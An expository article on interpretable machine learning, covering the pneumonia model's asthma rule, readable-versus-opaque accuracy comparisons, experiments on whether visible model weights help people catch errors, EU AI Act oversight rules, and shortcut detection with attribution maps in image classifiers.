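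| 0, after deleting the term | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| +0.5, after redrawing it | −1.7 | 15.4% |

Deleting the asthma term stops the model from lowering the predicted risk for asthmatic patients, but the model still treats asthma as harmless. Redrawing the term above zero fits medical knowledge better, but somebody has to choose how far above, and this is hard to estimate from the records because so few asthmatic patients in them went without intensive care. Either edit changes the prediction for every asthmatic patient and leaves the other curves unchanged. Caruana and colleagues also shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, which lets an editor remove one without biasing the predictions overall.

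Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the model's predicted risk. The 1990s study had not noticed these patterns, and finding them partly justified the earlier project's caution. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, and recommended investigating before editing the terms.

Another curve exposed a quirk in the data. The records gave a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the staff had entered every normal rate as zero. A hospital that recorded a normal pulse as 72 would give the model a value absent from its training data. A good test score would not have revealed this problem, because the test records also used zero for normal rates.

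The researchers showed this on stored records and did not report testing an edited model on patients. The case is good evidence that inspection can find a dangerous pattern before release, but it doesn't show how many deaths the repair would prevent.

### How accurate the model was

Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested them on another 4,352. They also trained models on 195,901 patients, using 3,956 input variables, to predict who would be back in hospital within 30 days. They compared their models with random forests and LogitBoost, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees.

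| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM, single variables only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model, GA2M, came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. But the pneumonia differences are small, and the table doesn't include a neural network. Some of GA2M's advantage over logistic regression also came from how the researchers prepared the data. For logistic regression, they used ranges that doctors had drawn up in the 1990s, such as ages 40 to 54. When they gave GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

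The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read in full. Caruana and colleagues suggested sorting the terms for each patient by how much they raise the risk. This makes a single prediction easier to follow, but it could hide a fault like the asthma one, since a term that wrongly lowers the risk would be near the bottom of the list.

### Do readable models have to be less accurate?

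In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. She disputed many practitioners' assumption that a readable model must give up accuracy. According to Sankaran's summary in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (2024), she claims that readable models can rival any black box, given enough ingenuity.

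One argument for this view is based on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If thousands of models perform almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Developers can check this roughly by fitting several unrelated methods. If all of them score about the same, a readable model probably will too. *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse your uninterpretable model*, a post on a statistics blog, sets out this reasoning. One reader replied that in his work on fires caused by electricity equipment, he had started with forests of decision trees, then found that a plain logistic regression did equally well.

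*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, argues that real data are messy and that people make worse decisions when they use such data with a complicated model they cannot check. The heart-rate code is a good example of what an opaque model might hide. The paper also claims that readable models do not generally lose accuracy on a fixed dataset with a fixed measure of success.

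Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 support a weaker version of this claim, limited to tabular data, where each column has its own meaning. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared modern GAMs with opaque models and found no strict trade-off. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that an EBM performed about as well as every competitor. The EBM scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained network. It processed data from 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

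Other results favour opaque models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM 0.900. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with good explanations can be the better choice, because the explanations recovered most of what the GAM would have shown. But this GAM used smooth curves called splines. Caruana and colleagues had found that spline models missed detail in the pneumonia data and scored closer to logistic regression than to GA2M, so some of the gap may come from the use of splines.

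The broadest comparison comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win on about ten datasets out of eleven. The following ratings come from a 99-entry leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a newer model. The last column converts each rating into an expected share of wins against the EBM.

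| Model | Readable? | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | No | 1,957 | 98% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | No | 1,359 | 65% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest | No | 1,173 | 39% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 18% |

(All except Kumo-Tabular are tuned versions that combine several settings.)

In 2019 the EBM's main competitors were boosted trees, and it should still outperform XGBoost on about one dataset in three. The newest pretrained networks outperform it almost every time. Elo ratings ignore the size of each win, so most of the wins in a 98% win rate could be too small to matter to a hospital, as in the cardiovascular study. But it is no longer safe to assume that a readable model will match the best opaque one on tabular data.

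The choice of readable model also matters. In tests in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on some datasets but failed on others, including one where it scored 0.358 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.974 for XGBoost and 0.932 for a single decision tree. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably ahead on yes-or-no questions like the pneumonia one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly recommends starting with a simple model, moving to more complex ones in steps and measuring the gain from each step.

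GAMs handle at most pairs of variables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many variables, though they remain competitive on small tables. They can also miss useful pairs. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) gives the example of two biomarkers that are highly predictive, but only together. An EBM chooses its pairs after fitting the single-variable curves, and Krishnamoorthy argues that it may give such a pair low priority.

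None of these averages measures accuracy on unusual inputs. TabArena includes only datasets that suit a random split into training and test data, and it leaves population changes to future work. Even the asthma rule improved a model's score, so a small lead in AUC is weak evidence that a model is safer for patients who differ from those in the records.

### Correlated variables

Editing one curve can fail when another variable carries the same information. Suppose the pneumonia records also listed inhaler prescriptions, which mostly go to people with asthma. Training might then split the −0.5 into −0.2 for asthma and −0.3 for the inhaler. Neither curve would look as alarming as the original, and deleting only the asthma term would leave the invented patient at −2.5, a risk of 7.6% instead of 10%.

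Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse. The inhaler term might then absorb nearly the whole −0.5, which would put her back at about 6%, and there would be no asthma curve to alert anyone to the problem. An editor therefore has to look for related variables and correct them together. Keeping a misleading variable in the model can be safer than removing it, because people can see and correct its effect.

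Adding a variable changes the curves too. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests that if developers add one closely correlated with asthma and retrain, the new model would probably associate asthma itself with a higher risk. A record of the care each patient received might be such a variable, but intensive care begins after the decision the model is meant to inform, so the hospital would not have that record when it needed the prediction. The curves describe exactly how the model calculates, but they can still be wrong about medicine, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of them as cause and effect.

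### Edits that do harm

Someone editing a model can also remove a real pattern. The pneumonia model's age curve drops above 100, so a patient of 101 gets a lower risk score than one of 90. Caruana and colleagues thought this was probably noise, since very few patients were over 95, but they allowed that people who reach 100 may be unusually hardy. The curve also jumps at 86. The jump could be due to chance, or doctors may have treated patients over 85 differently, which would make it another effect of care.

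*GAM Changer* (2021) describes a tool for making such repairs with a mouse. In its imagined example, users notice that the predicted risk of death rises by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and they replace the jump with a straight line from 81 to 87. The smoother curve matches what doctors expect, but as the paper acknowledges, finding out whether it is closer to the truth requires causal experiments and analysis. Developers can't find out by testing on the old records, because any bias in care affects those records too. Without new evidence, they can at most record each edit and the reason for it, so that others can challenge it later. Editing also depends on somebody noticing the odd curve, and experiments have cast doubt on how reliably people do so.

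### Values outside the observed range

The blood-measurement model described earlier became almost certain far from its data because its line kept rising. A curve built from trees instead stays flat beyond the last training value, because the trees have no splits there. The oldest patient in the pneumonia records was 106, so a patient of 115 would get the same age score, as would a patient of 45 whose age was mistyped as 450. The score can't keep rising towards 100%, which is an advantage, but the level it stays at may be based on two or three patients.

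Gaps inside the range are harder to spot because the curve continues across them. The pneumonia curve is flat between heart rates of 40 and 120, and a reader could take this to mean that the model had found no change in risk, when it had no patients in that range. Caruana and colleagues would therefore print a histogram of the data next to each curve. Those histograms would still not reveal a missing combination. The records might include many 20-year-olds and many patients with kidney failure but no 20-year-old with kidney failure. Unless the model has a term for the pair, it will add the two scores and return a normal-looking answer. Separately counting similar patients in the records would catch this, and would work equally well for an opaque model.

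### Images and text

A GAM's curves are readable only when each variable means something on its own, as age and temperature do. The brightness of a single pixel in a photograph means little, since a horse can stand anywhere in the frame. A GAM on raw pixels would have perhaps 50,000 curves, one per pixel, none of them informative, and it would classify badly because recognising an object depends on how many pixels relate to one another. The same problem arises with words, whose meaning depends on their neighbours. An image classifier can learn a bad rule, such as relying on a copyright tag that often accompanies pictures of horses, but no single curve would show it.

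MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) concluded that developers have no alternative to deep, opaque networks for images and text. Rudin and her colleagues disagree, arguing that readable designs can solve even the hardest image benchmarks. Those designs are neural networks that engineers have constrained so that people can understand some of their steps, but nobody can check the whole calculation the way a doctor can check the pneumonia curves.

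## An experiment on whether people catch errors when they can see the model

The researchers who found the asthma rule had time to search a model for faults, but most people who use a finished model judge one case at a time, with the model's answer already on the screen. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing the calculation helps such users catch the model's mistakes. Their four experiments had 3,800 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They preregistered every experiment, which means they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

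### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Participants used a linear model to help them estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. A linear model multiplies each input variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used two variables, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. Another version used six more variables, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway, but kept the same weights for bathrooms and floor area.

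Some participants saw a clear model with all its weights shown, and others saw a black box that showed only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. For all but one of the test apartments, the two versions gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, those with a model then guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

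Ten of the twelve apartments were typical. The researchers used the last two to exploit the model's weight for bathrooms. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-variable model valued it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would be valued at $816,000.

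Anyone who read the weights could work out that two extra bathrooms had added $700,000 to the price of a very small apartment. The researchers therefore expected people with the clear model to be better at correcting it.

### Worse corrections with the clear model

The table shows the averages for the ten typical apartments.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
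|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two variables | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight variables | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two variables | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight variables | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the clear two-variable model were by far the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely than people who were given the eight-variable black box. Following it would have helped them, since the model's error on these apartments averaged only about $180,000.

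On apartment 12, the average estimates of the four groups with a model ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People with a clear model stayed closer to its mistaken estimate of $1.5 million than people with a black-box model did. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If one person from the clear groups and one from the black-box groups were picked at random, the person from the clear groups would be closer to the model's estimate about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

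On apartment 11, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction. But people who could see the model's weights ended up further from the real price than people who had the model without its weights, by about 0.36 standard deviations. All the groups with a model did better than the model itself but worse than the people who had none, even though the model had helped on typical apartments.

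New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. The results were similar, but the gap on apartment 12 was larger, at about 0.34 standard deviations.

### When people estimated before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's prediction, and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

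$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who ignores the model scores 0, and someone who adopts its prediction scores 1.

The average was 0.64 for each clear model, 0.55 for the two-variable black box and 0.60 for the eight-variable one. The comparison that the researchers had planned, between the clear two-variable model and the eight-variable black box, showed no significant difference. Taken together, however, the two clear models did receive significantly more weight than the two black boxes, according to a table in the paper's appendix. The paper's conclusion that clarity does not make people follow a model more closely is therefore safest for the planned comparison. (A fifth group saw the black box's predictions under the label "Human Expert" and gave them about the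 same weight, 0.61.)

This time, showing people a clear model did no detectable harm. They corrected the predictions for both unusual apartments about as well as people who had a black box.

### A warning about unusual apartments

The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, used only the two-variable model and no longer asked people to guess its prediction. It reused apartment 12 and added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a warning in red above each of these two apartments. A 2018 version of the paper gives the wording: "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." A second line asked participants to take this into account.

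| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Clear model, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear model, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people with the clear model were again worse at correcting it, by about 0.36 standard deviations on each apartment. The warning improved the estimates in both groups and left no significant difference between them. The warning probably did not remove all of the error. An invented apartment has no known sale price, but $1.27 million is still over $450,000 more than the formula gives for the same floor area with one bathroom.

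The conditions in which the warning worked were also ideal. The researchers knew which apartments were odd, named the variables responsible and never flagged an ordinary apartment. A real product would need software to detect unusual cases, which makes mistakes. If 100 of every 10,000 cases were unusual, and a detector flagged 90 of them along with 5% of the ordinary cases, it would issue 585 warnings, of which 495, or 85%, would be false alarms. Users might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

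### Anchoring or information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes for the harm. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, each participant's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People with the clear two-variable model guessed its predictions well, so for apartment 12 they saw a figure that was far too high. People with a black box wrongly assumed the model's prediction would account for the odd layout, and their lower guesses may have pulled their estimates in the right direction. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own earlier estimate instead.

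The other proposed cause is information overload, meaning that people focused so much on the weights and sums that they overlooked the bathrooms. Participants in the third experiment had already considered every apartment without the model, so they were more likely to have noticed the odd ones.

The fourth experiment counts against anchoring on the guess as the main cause, since removing the guessing step did not reduce the harm. Overload fits the effect of the warning. It also fits the results for the clear eight-variable model, which displayed the most information and led to the worst guesses and slightly worse estimates on typical apartments.

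But two weights and a constant are not much to read. Eight weights should also distract people more than two, yet in the first experiment the number of variables made no significant difference to how well people corrected apartment 12. Another possible explanation is that visible arithmetic makes a figure look justified. Someone who sees that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 has a reason to accept a prediction of $1.5 million, whereas someone with a black box sees only the prediction. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that understanding a model might make people follow it more closely. A warning would weaken this effect as well as distraction, and the researchers did not interview participants or track where they looked, so the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

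The paper suggests hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. This should help if the problem is overload, but if the arithmetic itself is persuasive, it could still mislead people whenever they look at it. The paper also suggests asking for the user's own estimate first. The third experiment supports this, although it changed several things at once. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a discussion of research on over-reliance, cites other evidence that an independent first judgment can reduce it.

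### Whether experts do better

The participants were members of the public who spent a short time on an unfamiliar task and received the same pay regardless of accuracy. Professionals know more and have more at stake, but they also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the figures may overstate the effect in ordinary practice.

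*Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians, like the general public in an earlier study, trusted an AI system's false claim that some patients were more sensitive to a treatment. They gave those patients the treatment more often and thought it worked better for them, although the results they saw showed no difference. This happened even when the treatment didn't help anyone.

Both experiments show that expertise only partly protects against wrong advice, but neither isolates the effect of showing how a model works. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of images from the training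 data.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions, then to 14.3 with the explanations. With ten clinicians, the second drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of explanations also varied widely, and some clinicians did worse with them. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and prior opinion of AI did not predict who would improve. The clinicians were also slightly more confident when they saw explanations.

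The study did not focus on unusual images, so it was not an expert version of the apartment test. Its results suggest that an average can hide users who perform worse with a display, and that a hospital might not be able to identify them in advance.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Some reviews are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 34 studies that measured the effect on clinicians' decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnoses and only four found no change. However, many of these studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI help, which mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. In the ultrasound study, the same comparison would have attributed a reduction of 9.2 days to explainable AI, although the predictions alone accounted for 7.8 days.

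Better evidence comes from experiments, such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), that give everyone the advice but only some people the explanation, and that measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. In that experiment, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall gain was real, but it came from people accepting more of the correct advice. On unusual inputs, where more of the advice is likely to be wrong, the same explanations would help less.

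People can also value explanations that do not protect them from wrong advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants judged factual claims with an AI system's help. They rated its explanations as useful, and one reported using them to spot errors in the system's logic, but the explanations made no significant difference to how often participants accepted wrong advice.

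The form of the explanation and the reader's background may both affect how often people accept wrong AI suggestions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their own answer for a wrong AI suggestion. With text explanations, people without experience of AI did so 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. With bar charts, the rate for experienced people was 59.0%. The study did not formally test these differences.

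*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes at least one clinical experiment in which clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review associates such results with relevant, good-quality explanations that match clinical reasoning, and with signals of how certain the system is. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but that clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong.

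Explanations seem to succeed when they give people something they can check against their own knowledge. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* similarly concludes that explanations work best in fairly simple tasks, when they clarify the relevant evidence and the advice is accurate. The apartment model's weights allowed such a check, but only for someone who thought to ask whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment. The researchers asked this kind of question before the test, when they used the visible weights to find inputs on which the model would fail. They noted that this would have been harder with a black box. Yet seeing the weights hindered participants when they priced apartments during the test.

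### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on users to catch errors in high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must cover its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could create risks. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies and override its output. The article also requires providers to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

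These duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

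The Act does not require providers to show users every weight, and a specific warning about small apartments with many bathrooms would suit Article 13 better than a list of coefficients. The experiments cast more doubt on the assumption that informed people will notice the cases a model gets wrong. General awareness of a system's faults may not be enough either. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether a debugging exercise that exposed an AI system's weaknesses would help 234 people judge when to rely on it. They relied on the system less afterwards but were no better at judging when to do so.

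Neither article requires a provider to show that overseers catch more errors with the information than without it. A provider could test this by giving two groups of intended users the same cases, including unusual ones where the output is known to be wrong, and showing only one group the explanations. The provider would need to count how many right outputs users override as well as how many wrong ones, because a display that makes users reject everything would otherwise look like a success.

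## An image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

Engineers mostly depend on post-hoc explanations to find out what an image classifier has learned. In a well-known success of this approach, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier that scored well on the horses in PASCAL VOC 2007 (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). Researchers had used this public collection of 9,963 photographs, showing 20 kinds of object, for years to compare classifiers. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, and the classifier had learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse.

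When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. They call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. As with the asthma rule, ordinary testing had not exposed the shortcut, because the test photographs also included tagged horses.

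### Two classifiers with almost the same score

The classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. It measured small patterns such as edges all over a picture, summarised them for eight areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), and gave each number in these summaries a weight. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the separate areas encouraged it to learn cues that stay in the same place from picture to picture, as the tag did.

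The classifier was compared with a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on a later edition of PASCAL VOC. Erasing the copyright tag barely changed the network's output.

The usual score for this task is average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs of horses above the others. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% on horses and the network 81.6%, so the scores did not show how differently the two worked. In hindsight, the small gap was odd, because the Fisher vector classifier was far behind on other farm animals. On cows it scored 47.6% and the network 61.1%, and on sheep it scored 49.6% and the network 74.0%.

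The Fisher vector classifier similarly recognised boats by the water in the lower part of the picture. The researchers gave it a photograph of a shipwreck on land, which was an unusual input even without editing. The classifier found strong evidence against a boat and labelled the picture "aeroplane". The network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck.

The comparison cannot show whether design or training data explains the difference between the two classifiers, because they differed in both. ImageNet has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so the neural network had learned what such animals look like before it saw any PASCAL photographs. The comparison also does not show that neural networks avoid shortcuts, since this network had one of its own.

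### Tracing a score back to the pixels

An attribution map gives every pixel a number for its share in a model's output and usually displays these numbers as colours. Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule is

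$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}.$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. A lower unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the units above. Because each step preserves the total relevance, the relevances of all the pixels should add up to the original score.

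Suppose a unit has two inputs. Input A has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 6. Input B has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 2. If the unit's relevance is 4, A receives 6/8 of it, which is 3, and B receives 2/8, which is 1.

Negative weights complicate this. If B's weight is −2, its contribution is −4 and the contributions add up to 2. A now receives 6/2 of the relevance, or 12, and B receives −4/2 of it, or −8. These shares grow without limit as the contributions get closer to cancelling out, so researchers have devised other rules. One rule divides the relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, then multiplies the positive shares by 2 and the negative shares by −1. Another ignores negative contributions.

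| Rule | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 12 | −8 | 4 |
| Separate shares, multiplied by 2 and −1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Positive contributions only | 4 | 0 | 4 |

All three rules preserve the total, so we cannot use it to tell which rule describes the unit best. Lapuschkin and colleagues used separate shares for the network that classified photographs and mostly positive contributions for other networks that played video games. An attribution map therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as the model's calculation, which is one reason to test whether it is faithful.

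Unlike relevance propagation, many other methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. In the game *Breakout*, where a network has to keep a ball in play, relevance propagation highlighted the ball, while gradient maps highlighted the area around it. A plausible reason is that moving the ball into that area would change the network's score the most.

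### Searching many maps at once

For the Fisher vector classifier, relevance propagation produced maps that highlighted the corner with the copyright tag. To find a shortcut this way, someone has to look at the right map, and few people have time to study thousands of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps into groups so that a person can look at a few from each.

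The software makes a map for every picture in a class and shrinks it, in this study to 20 by 20 squares. It then links each map to the maps most like it and counts the groups that these links form. To do this it builds a table $W$ of the links, where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$, and computes

$$L = D - W,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal table with the total strength of each map's links. The eigenvalues of $L$, a set of numbers that summarise the table, reveal the groups. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.

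Suppose four maps have a link of strength 1 between maps 1 and 2 and another between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 connects maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues are about 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The jump after the second value still indicates two groups.

The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One showed a horse and rider, and another showed hurdles and similar objects from riding events. The other two showed the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. When the researchers applied the same analysis to the photographs themselves, they found only one main group, because tagged and untagged photographs look similar overall.

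The analysis also found that the network used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the space differently strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

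This is better evidence for transparency than the horse tag, since it shows that inspection can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. But the method finds patterns that recur in the maps, and both shortcuts were at the edges of the picture, so it would probably miss a cue that appears in a different place each time or affects the whole picture, such as a slight difference in brightness. A person also has to decide whether each group reflects a fault. Hurdles are a poor reason to classify a picture as a horse, but some people might accept a rider as useful evidence.

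### COVID-19 models that used markers and shoulders

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their positive examples came from an existing collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites. Their negative examples came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

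The models did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays, which came from a single region, also did well on X-rays from their own sources and badly on others. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

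Attribution maps suggested a cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers that label a patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists normally use to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues then trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs, which shows that the images contained real signs of disease, but also frequently added or removed markers.

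The researchers tested these suspicions by editing X-rays. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image (a log-odds change of +13.85) and fell about 280-fold for the positive one (−5.63). In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. For each test, the researchers also made 1,000 random edits of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. The figures come from individual images, so they show that the model could use these cues but not how often it did.

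A test at another hospital may not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in patients' positions in both the American and the Spanish data, so relying on it could improve a model's results in either place. They conclude that hospitals should require explanations before using such models. In their own study, however, it was the outside test that revealed the failure, while the maps suggested a cause that the edits then confirmed.

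A simpler check is to remove the part of the input that should matter and see whether the model still performs well. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes earlier research in which some COVID-19 models did equally well with the lungs hidden. It also describes a test for Alzheimer's disease that was almost 100% accurate on the silent parts of speech recordings. This check needs no attribution map, but somebody has to know which part of the input should matter.

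### Maps that stay the same when the model changes

An attribution map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests to detect this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erases everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should change considerably. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

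Plain gradient maps and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed. Its map of a bird hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a trained model.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a third kind of map, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. They cite a proof that one version of relevance propagation gives the same result in ReLU networks without added constants. After they replaced many of the weights, the bird was still visible in the maps, but so many values had switched between positive and negative that the correlation with the original map was close to zero. A viewer who goes by the outline could therefore mistake a meaningless map for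 a good one.

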